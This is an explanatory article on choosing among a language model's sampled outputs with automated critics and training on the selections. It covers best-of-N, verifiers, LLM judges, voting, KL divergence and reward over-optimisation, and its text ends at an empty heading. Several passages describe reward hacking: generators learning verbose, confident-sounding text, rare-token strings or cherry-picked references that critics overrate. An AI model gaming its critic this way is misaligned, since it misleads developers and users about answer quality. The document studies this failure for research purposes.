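# Using an automated critic to choose among a model's outputs and to train on the choices

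## What generators and automated critics do

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers, some better than others. Since about 2020, developers have built systems that sort these answers without a person reading each one. A language model, called the generator, produces several candidate outputs for a prompt, and an automated critic scores each one. The critic can be any automatic scorer, from a neural network that learned from human judgements to a twenty-line test script. Developers can use the scores to choose which candidate a user receives and what to train the generator on next.

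Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the generator produces four answers. The first explains that air scatters short-wavelength light more strongly than long-wavelength light. The second claims that the sky reflects the sea. The third explains scattering correctly, but only after a long history of optics, and the fourth breaks off mid-sentence. The critic takes the question and each answer as input and gives the answers scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. These scores come from a worked example in Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026); the question is only an illustration. A line of code selects the answer with the highest score, so the user sees only the first explanation. This is best-of-N sampling with N equal to four. It does not change the generator, and the next person who asks will get the highest-scoring of four new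 answers.

Suppose the developer also saves the question and the winning answer, does the same for thousands of other prompts, and trains the generator to reproduce the winning answers, much as it would learn from answers written by people. The generator should then be more likely to write the scattering explanation on its first attempt. This method is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, after a statistical technique that draws samples from a convenient distribution and discards those that fail a check.

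This only works if the candidates differ, so developers sample at a temperature above zero. Temperature controls how often the generator departs from its most likely next token, and Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range. At zero, four runs would produce nearly the same answer. If every candidate is wrong, the critic cannot select a correct one. The share of tasks on which at least one of N candidates is correct, called coverage or pass@N, is therefore the highest success rate any selection method can reach.

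### What goes into a critic and what comes out

A reward model takes in a prompt and one response and puts out a single number. Developers usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model, then train it on pairs of responses in which somebody marked one as better. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the model puts the probability that a judge prefers A at

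1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predicted preferences, so a score of 0.7 does not mean 70 per cent of anything. If the four scores above came from such a model, the gap of 0.4 between the scattering answer and the sea answer would mean roughly a 60 per cent chance that an annotator prefers the scattering answer. That is much less decisive than one might assume from the ranking alone.

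A verifier's output is easier to interpret because it estimates the probability that a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The verifier learns from solutions labeled right or wrong. An outcome reward model, one common design, makes this estimate after every token, and the developer combines the estimates into one score by taking their mean, minimum or product. The product shrinks as solutions get longer because it multiplies numbers below one. A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad argument can still get a low score.

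An LLM judge is a language model that takes in written instructions, a prompt and one or two responses, and outputs text. Lambert reprints the instructions from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. They tell the judge to compare two answers, give a short explanation and then output a fixed code for A, B or a tie, which ordinary software can read. They also tell it to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests the designers worried that these would bias its choice. Comparing every pair among four candidates takes six calls to such a judge, while rating each answer on its own takes four.

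Some critics contain no neural network. A unit test runs a piece of code on inputs with known correct outputs and returns pass or fail, and a suite of tests gives the fraction passed. For mathematics, a script can compare a final answer with an answer key. These programs give exact results for the cases they cover but no information about anything else.

### Three uses of a score

Selection at inference, when the model answers a user, uses computing power on every question. Best-of-16 requires generating and scoring sixteen answers each time. Lambert notes that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, and there the extra expense presumably makes commercial sense.

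With supervised fine-tuning on selected outputs, the developer generates and scores many candidates once, for training, and the finished model then answers in a single attempt without a critic. Fine-tuning also changes the generator's parameters, which affects its behaviour on prompts that no critic scored.

Reinforcement learning updates the generator using the scores themselves. Lambert simplifies the update to the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely, multiplied by a number for how good that output was. In the example, the four scores average 0.425. A simple scheme subtracts the average, which leaves +0.275 for the scattering answer, −0.125 for the sea, +0.075 for the history of optics and −0.225 for the fragment. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to these numbers. The rambling history of optics, which fine-tuning on winners would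 have discarded, becomes slightly more likely, and the two bad answers serve as examples of what to avoid. The generator then produces new candidates, the critic scores them, and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches.

Selection and fine-tuning on winners require a critic only to judge finished candidates, not to comment on a draft so that it can be revised. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) separates judging whether an answer has flaws from writing a critique and from using the critique to rewrite the answer. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, "critic" instead means a value function, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come from a half-finished output and supplies a baseline for training updates.

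### Why judging can be easier than producing

A critic is useful only if it can recognise a better answer than the generator would typically write. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly states the underlying assumption that, for many tasks people want solved, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" could mean requiring less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal definition of difficulty in computational complexity theory. For example, a user can see that a program won a game of Go without knowing which moves won it, whereas the learning algorithm has to work out those moves.

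Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but not always. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the examples of a sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check, and a website that takes engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. But he notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. More usefully for anyone building a critic, Wei observes that preparation can make checking easier. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written test cases with ample coverage, checking the next thousand submissions is quick.

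*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves mathematically that a critic can recognise correct answers without being able to write them. The proof concerns critics that consist of a language model's own probabilities, where a response scores well if the model makes it more likely than a reference model does. Such a critic can score correct responses above incorrect ones by a fixed margin even though the model's chance of writing a correct response has grown by no more than a constant factor. If the reference model had one chance in a trillion of success, ten chances in a trillion might be enough for a reliable critic, though the model would still almost never write a correct response. The paper's example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. A proposed route can be checked by ticking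 off the points, but finding one in a large network is a famously hard problem.

The proof shows that the gap can exist but doesn't establish that it does for a given task. Leike and colleagues concede that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is about as much work as giving it, though they think evaluation becomes easier than generation again when the user also wants an explanation. Saunders and colleagues list "evaluation is not always easier than generation" among the limitations of their own approach. Their example is the question of how to solve climate change, which leads to economic questions that in turn require predictions about the climate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes the advantage of evaluation over generation as an implicit assumption of much work on self-improving models. It cites research that found this advantage fragile when the verifier is imperfect, and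 other research in which the ability to generate seemed to exceed the ability to check.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argues that it is much easier to confirm a bug in code once somebody has pointed it out than to find it. That seems right, but confirming that one bug exists is different from confirming that there are none, and giving code a top score amounts to something like the second claim. A critic that cannot certify any program as free of bugs may still rank the better of two programs first more often than chance, and best-of-N selection needs only such a ranking. Saunders and colleagues likewise care mostly about telling better answers from worse ones on the same question, since a critic can look accurate across many questions just by detecting which ones are hard.

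The other attraction is that no person has to look at each output. Reinforcement learning can take weeks of real-time play to master a single Atari game, and Leike and colleagues point out that human feedback on every interaction would usually be impractical at that scale. A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements and can then score as many outputs as the developer generates. People do their work earlier, when they label the comparisons, write the judge's instructions or design the tests. Any mistake they make at that stage carries over into every score.

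### The score is a stand-in

A critic returns a proxy score, the number that selection or training pushes upward. The developer wants a good answer, and the gold score is whatever better measure of that the developer can get. It might be a careful rating by an expert or the result of tests that played no part in training. In research it is sometimes a second, more trustworthy reward model. "Gold" means only that the score is closer than the proxy to what the developer wants. Gold scores are usually impractical to compute for every candidate.

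A proxy can track quality well across ordinary outputs and still fail once somebody starts optimising it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One example in machine learning from before chatbots is BLEU, a formula that researchers commonly use to grade machine translation by counting overlaps with a reference translation. Leike and colleagues cite it as a metric that produces degenerate results when a system optimises it directly.

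Each score can be treated as the answer's true quality plus the critic's error on that answer. Choosing the highest of many scores favours good answers, but it also favours answers on which the error happens to be large and positive, and a bigger pool contains more extreme errors. Training adds a worse problem, which researchers call reward hacking, because the generator can learn to produce the kind of output that the critic overrates. Lambert mentions verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful, and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output. Reward hacking can lead to over-optimisation, the measured pattern in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

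Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised generator may score just as well on new prompts, but the scores measure the wrong thing. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable whenever the reward comes from a learned model, though this may be too strong for light uses such as picking the best of four outputs.

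To say how much pressure a generator has been under, researchers need a measure of how far its outputs have moved, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q, it is the sum over all possible outputs y of

P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a generator used British spelling in half of its answers before training and uses it in nine out of ten afterward. Counting only the choice of spelling, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Researchers often call it "KL distance", but it is not strictly a distance because swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

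In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the critic's score. The penalty is large when the new generator assigns high probability to text that the original would almost never have written, and critics are often least reliable on such text. Best-of-N doesn't change the generator's parameters, but it changes the distribution of answers that reach the user, so researchers can also compute a KL divergence for it and compare it with training on the same scale. KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. For example, a move to American spelling in nine answers out of ten would also come to 0.37 nats.

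## Picking among samples with a learned scorer

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried best-of-N with a reward model on summaries of Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons in which a person marked the better of two summaries of the same post. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, starting from a language model that could already write summaries. Then they drew N summaries from a generator at temperature 0.7 and kept the one that scored highest, with N ranging from 8 to 2,048.

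"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes best-of-N as an inefficient way to optimise, and uses it mostly to compare critics and to produce new summaries for people to judge. Its main results come from reinforcement learning against the critic. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter generator trained this way to the human-written originals 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a generator ten times the size that had only learned to imitate such originals. But reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter generator took about 320 GPU-days, whereas best-of-N needed no further training of the generator. When both methods reached the same average score from the critic, people judged the summaries about equally good.

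Reinforcement learning had moved the generator's output much further to get there. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives the KL divergence. If a summary scores higher than a fraction u of everything the generator would write, best-of-N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely to reach the user, because the other N − 1 candidates must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

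ln N − (N − 1)/N,

provided that no two outputs tie. This comes to 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512, while the final generators from reinforcement learning were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. Once N is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats, so best-of-N is a gentle form of optimisation even when it is an expensive one.

The result also depended on the critic. Stiennon and colleagues repeated the selection with ROUGE, a formula that counts overlaps with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models.

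### A verifier that learns from the generator's mistakes

School arithmetic problems, unlike summaries, have answer keys. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They used the answers to train a critic without having people grade solutions.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" fine-tuned a GPT-3 generator on 7,500 training problems for two epochs (passes through the data). The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, about 750,000 in total, and each was labeled by whether its final number matched the answer key. The verifier started as a copy of the generator with one extra output. It trained for one epoch on the labeled solutions, predicting after every token whether the solution would turn out correct. For each test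 problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest.

Stopping the generator's training after two epochs preserved its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries. With longer training, its single best guess kept improving, but coverage peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply because the generator had become overconfident and its solutions too similar. The labels were also imperfect, since solutions that reached the right number through faulty reasoning went into the training data as correct.

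A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator answering once. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. But writing 100 solutions with the small generator takes roughly three times as much computation as writing one with the large generator, and the verifier still has to read them all. The method did not help when the training set was small, apparently because the verifier memorised answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking solutions thoroughly.

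In "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", accuracy rose with the number of ranked solutions up to 400 per problem, then began to fall. The paper attributes the decline to larger searches being more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Letting several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy further. The best number of voting solutions was three to five out of 100, and about 30 out of 3,200.

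### Selection against reinforcement learning

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text-based web browser, so that it could search, collect quotations and write a long answer with references. They trained the reward model on around 16,000 human comparisons of such answers. With the 175-billion-parameter generator, people preferred best-of-64 answers to answers produced without selection 68 per cent of the time, while they preferred answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning to that same baseline only 58 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 0.75 and 0.32, so selection gained more than twice as much. People also preferred the best-of-64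 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time.

This result favors selection, but it doesn't compare the two algorithms on equal terms. Best-of-64 runs 64 browsing sessions per question, while reinforcement learning runs only one. Nakano and colleagues note that the extra sessions let the model visit many more websites, and that the reward model can then score what was found with hindsight. The reward model was also trained mostly on outputs from the imitation-trained generator and from best-of-N, so it may have been less reliable on the text that reinforcement learning produced. Finally, reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, which best-of-N does not.

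Applying best-of-N to the generator trained with reinforcement learning added little over best-of-N alone. Both methods exploit the same reward model, and reinforcement learning makes the candidates less varied, which leaves less to choose from. For a fixed inference budget, Nakano and colleagues found it efficient to sample 4 answers from a 760-million-parameter generator, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter one and 64 from a 175-billion-parameter one. They still considered reinforcement learning useful when the budget per question is small.

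They also worried that the reward model could favor answers with cherry-picked references that look convincing, because annotators judged factual claims by the references attached to them.

### Coverage and selection

A system that returns one of N answers can fail because no candidate is right, or because the critic picks a wrong one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance of success as a product:

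P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the critic selects it, given that it exists).

The first factor is coverage, which can become very high with many samples. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and found that coverage kept growing as the number of samples, N, rose across four orders of magnitude. The growth was often nearly linear in the logarithm of N. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one sample and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent in a single attempt. But the 56 per cent counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches works, so a developer gets that gain only if the tests are good enough to identify the working patch. In domains without an automatic check, the results of selecting by reward model or majority vote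 levelled off beyond several hundred samples.

Coverage grows more slowly than it would if every problem were equally hard. Iyengar reanalysed the samples from *Large Language Monkeys* and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, succeeds in 27 per cent of attempts at an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. With equally hard problems, ten attempts would give 96 per cent coverage, but the measured figure is 61 per cent because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Generators also tend to fail on the same problems, so adding a different one helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Mixing in Google's Gemma-7B raised success by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points that independent failures would have predicted.

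The levelling off has a simple cause. Suppose a generator is right 30 per cent of the time, and a pass-or-fail critic accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 27 right answers and 7 wrong ones on average, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right 79 per cent of the time. Generating another thousand candidates doesn't change that ratio. Coverage passes 99.9 per cent at about 20 samples, but the system stays at 79. In general, if p is the generator's accuracy and the critic accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, each candidate has a chance s = tp + f(1 − p) of acceptance, and Iyengar's formula for the success rate is

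(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second bracket approaches one, so the first bracket is the ceiling. If the system instead returns the highest-scoring candidate, the ceiling is the share of right answers among candidates with the very highest scores, which could be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw past 400 solutions would be expected if wrong answers were more common among the very highest scores than slightly below them.

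When there are few samples, a critic can lower the success rate by rejecting correct ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software issues, a coding agent resolved 32.5 per cent of issues in one attempt. When Iyengar required the patch to pass a language-model verifier at a threshold of 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1 per cent, because the verifier rejected working patches and the agent had no second attempt.

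### What voting achieves without a critic

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, groups the N candidates by their final answer and returns the most common one. It takes little extra computation once the candidates exist, and it needs no training data or second model. However, it only works when software can match the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Voting can't pick a winner among fifty essays on the same question, because they would all be different and each would get one vote.

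*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that voting accuracy converges to a limit as samples increase, and that the limit depends only on the generator's distribution of answers. For example, if a generator gives the right answer to a problem 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a vote over enough samples will almost always return the wrong answer, even though coverage approaches 100 per cent. On the MATH problems above, the accuracy of voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct samples levels off near 43 per cent, while coverage reaches 98 per cent.

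Voting can use a critic's scores to weight each candidate. In the example, if right answers score 0.8 on average and the popular wrong answer scores 0.5, the weighted totals are 0.24 and 0.20, so the right answer wins. *Inference Scaling Laws* shows that weighted voting has a higher limit than plain voting as long as the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Weighted voting seems a safer way to use a mediocre critic than picking the highest-scoring candidate, because one overrated candidate can't decide the outcome alone.

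### When more judging repeats the same mistake

By 2026 the gap between coverage and selection had narrowed on some tasks and remained wide on others. Iyengar tested several critics on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). Choosing the candidate scored highest by Weaver, a critic that combines the scores of many weak verifiers, gave 86 to 93 per cent accuracy on MATH-500 as N rose from 4 to 64, compared with about 81 per cent for selection by LLM judges. On GPQA the same method reached only about 43 per cent, which was worse than asking a single judge once (46 to 49 per cent). The candidates came from public releases of older models, so the accuracy figures are dated, but a reversal this large is a good reason to test a critic before using it on a new kind of task.

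Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict favours whichever verdict each call is more likely to give, right or wrong. This improves an unreliable judge if its mistakes are random, but a judge that accepts a plausible wrong answer once will tend to accept it again, and so will other judges. If each call has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, a majority of nine calls accepts it about 90 per cent of the time. If the chance is 30 per cent, the majority accepts it about 10 per cent of the time.

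Repeated calls also make the acceptance of correct answers more reliable, so whether they lower the ceiling depends on both effects. Iyengar proves that extra calls hurt exactly when they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. He measured both rates with a pool of eight LLM judges, drawing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent, a proportionally larger increase for wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The damage was small, with final accuracy changing by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, but the eight extra calls per candidate brought no real benefit.

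On GPQA, the extra calls reduced the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised it for right answers. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64. Even on GPQA, nine calls per candidate was a poor use of a fixed compute budget, because each call used as much compute as generating another answer.

A critic's error rates also depend on which generator it judges. Iyengar took programs that had passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and checked them against more thorough tests. The rate at which wrong programs passed the original tests rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate was almost perfectly correlated with the generators' ability. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes that less thorough tests miss.

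For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. But when Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. The reward models had been giving higher scores to the stronger generator's answers, right and wrong alike. A uniform shift doesn't affect which of a single generator's answers ranks first, so it matters mainly for systems that use a fixed pass mark or pool candidates from several generators. A developer can correct it by re-measuring the critic on the new generator's answers, whereas a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust.

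Iyengar advises labeling a small pilot set and using it to choose the generators, the number of samples and the amount of judging. On new tasks, planners calibrated this way came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest generator, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

### Telling selection from solving

If a developer pairs a weak generator with a much stronger critic and accuracy rises, the critic may have solved the problem independently and picked the candidate that matched its own answer. In that case, it would be cheaper to have the critic answer directly.

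*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study funded by Meta, separates a critic's ability to select an answer from its ability to solve the question itself, using multiple-choice questions about long videos. The generator, Qwen3.5-27B, answers each question eight times. A second model, the critic, sees frames from the video and is asked to pick one of the eight answers. The researchers then give the critic the same question without the candidates and subtract this accuracy from its accuracy as a selector to get the Selection Increment. They also use strict scoring, which credits a correct pick only if the generator proposed it. The usual scoring also credits correct options that were not among the candidates, and as many as 13 per cent of a weak critic's picks fell outside the candidates.

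On Video-Holmes, a benchmark of 1,837 six-option questions, a single answer was right 55.6 per cent of the time and the majority vote 58.9 per cent. At least one of the eight answers was right for 78.8 per cent of the questions. The critics tested on it included Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, and two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The vote's accuracy varies slightly between rows because not every critic gave a valid answer to every question.

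| Critic | Answering alone | Choosing among candidates | Selection Increment | Against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

The weakest critic gained the most from seeing the candidates but still did worse than counting votes. It was so poor at answering alone that almost any list of plausible candidates would have helped it. Muse Spark beat the vote but gained only 2.5 points from seeing the candidates, so most of its success came from its own ability to answer. On TempCompass, another video benchmark, Muse Spark beat the vote by 7.9 points but would have done about a point better without the candidates. A developer who looked only at the margin over the vote would have wrongly credited selection for that gain, when choosing among the candidates had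 slightly reduced it.

Even the wins on Video-Holmes are tentative. The study's strongest margin there was not statistically significant under strict scoring after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and they do not claim it as a win. The 78.8 per cent coverage also overstates how much a better selector could recover. Eight random guesses among six options would include the right one about 77 per cent of the time, so some of the correct candidates are probably lucky guesses with no sound reasoning for a critic to recognise.

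Some critics did little to evaluate the answers. When Qwen3.5-27B judged its own candidates on TempCompass, it agreed with the most common answer 95.1 per cent of the time, so it gave nearly the same results as a majority vote but took longer. Phi-3.5-Vision was biased toward options near the top of the list. On the EgoSchema benchmark, the last option was correct for 23.4 per cent of questions, but Phi-3.5-Vision picked it for only 13.4 per cent.

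No critic in the study improved on the vote where the vote was right about 87 per cent of the time or more, and on VRBench, where the vote reached 91 per cent, both frontier models did significantly worse than the vote. The researchers therefore advise checking the vote's accuracy on labeled examples before using a critic. If the vote leaves room for improvement, they suggest a critic that is clearly stronger than the generator and from a different model family, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. If that critic can't beat the vote, they recommend using either the vote or the critic's own answer, whichever was more accurate. The critic's own answer was more accurate on TempCompass with Muse Spark, while the vote was more accurate on MLVU-Test, the last of the study's five video benchmarks.

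## How far a critic's score can be pushed

Adding candidates can only raise the winner's expected score. Its actual quality may level off or fall, as accuracy did past 400 solutions in experiments by Cobbe and colleagues. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao set out some mathematics for tracking score and quality together. They assume access to the true objective and measure how its average after selection changes as the KL divergence from the original generator grows.

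Hilton and Gao estimate the average true quality of the samples best-of-N selects by using a single pool of samples. They rank the pool by the critic's score and count how often each sample would win among N drawn from it at random. In a pool of 100, the top sample wins 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs, the second wins 98 and the last wins none. Weighting each sample's true quality by its share of wins gives the expected result of best-of-2. The same pool works for every N up to 100, which avoids running best-of-N many times on new samples, a method that takes a lot of compute when N is large.

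### Where the winner comes from

Let F(s) be the share of the generator's outputs that score s or lower. The best of N independent draws scores s or lower only if all N draws do, so the probability of that is

F(s)^N.

If a fraction F of the generator's outputs score below a given value, the best of N independent outputs scores below it with probability F^N. The median winner of 16 is therefore at about the 96th percentile of the generator's outputs, because 0.96^16 is roughly a half. Differentiating F^N with respect to F gives N × F^(N−1), the factor used to derive the KL formula, ln N − (N − 1)/N.

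| N | Median winner's percentile | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate by the critic's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.1 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 95.8 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 98.9 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The last column is N/(N + 1), the chance that the selected output, the highest-scoring of N, outscores one ordinary output. Counting the ordinary output, there are N + 1 outputs drawn from the model. If no two scores tie, each output is equally likely to have the highest score, so the ordinary output scores highest with probability 1/(N + 1).

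These win rates hold for quality only if the critic is perfect. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers won 68 per cent of human comparisons, compared with the 98.5 per cent in the table. Some of that gap must come from annotators who disagree with one another, and the rest from the reward model's errors.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for several years, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator that writes one of two answers with equal probability, and a critic that prefers one of them. Selection can at most make the preferred answer certain, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and grows without limit as N increases. The win rate in this case cannot exceed 75 per cent, counting ties as half a win, because the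 opposing answer is often the same.

The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the likeliest output is small. That holds for long answers, which the generator almost never repeats word for word. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula noticeably overestimates the divergence even when N is about 20. Because the true divergence is never larger than the one plotted, this error does not make best-of-N look better than it is in published charts of quality against KL.

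### A measured rise and fall

Tracking a decline in quality precisely would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second, larger critic instead of people. This was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system, and they treated its score as the gold score. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. They held back a tenth of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

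The gold score rose, peaked and fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over the original generator fitted

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and critic. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at the start and β is how strongly the critic's errors bend the curve down. The second curve can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

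The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score has gained α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence because d is its square root. If the peak came at 3 nats, or N of about 54, the gain would reach zero at 12 nats, which would take best-of-N more than 400,000 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

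Gao and colleagues chose the parabola after seeing data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the curve still predicted the gold score well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They tested the reinforcement-learning curve less stringently, by fitting it to the low-KL part of existing runs and extrapolating to the rest.

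Larger proxies could be optimised against further before quality began to fall, because β shrank as the proxy grew with either method. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size and only β changed. The generator's size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter generator started from a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Only two generator sizes were tested, so this is suggestive at most.

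More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits the highest gold gain across the tested values of N to a simpler curve, a + b × √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Returns diminish steadily on this curve, with the square root rising by 0.41 between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons and by 0.32 between 100,000 and a million. The same shape appeared when an idealised form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-N.

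Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce either the improvement or the decline in gold score. Hilton and Gao had already remarked that "not all nats are equal". A generator can drift in ways unrelated to the score, which adds KL divergence without adding optimisation, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods. The methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had a similar effect to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

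One example behind the experiment's averages is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for which the proxy had 12 million parameters.

| N | Answer that best-of-N kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something full of holes, for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
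| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Choosing among ten samples gave the right answer, but adding more samples led to a wrong one. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. It is an imperfect critic, and the experiment measures only how far the proxies fall short of it. Any mismatch between the gold model and what people want is additional error, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have common blind spots that a comparison with human judges would have revealed.

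### Errors that slow selection without reversing it

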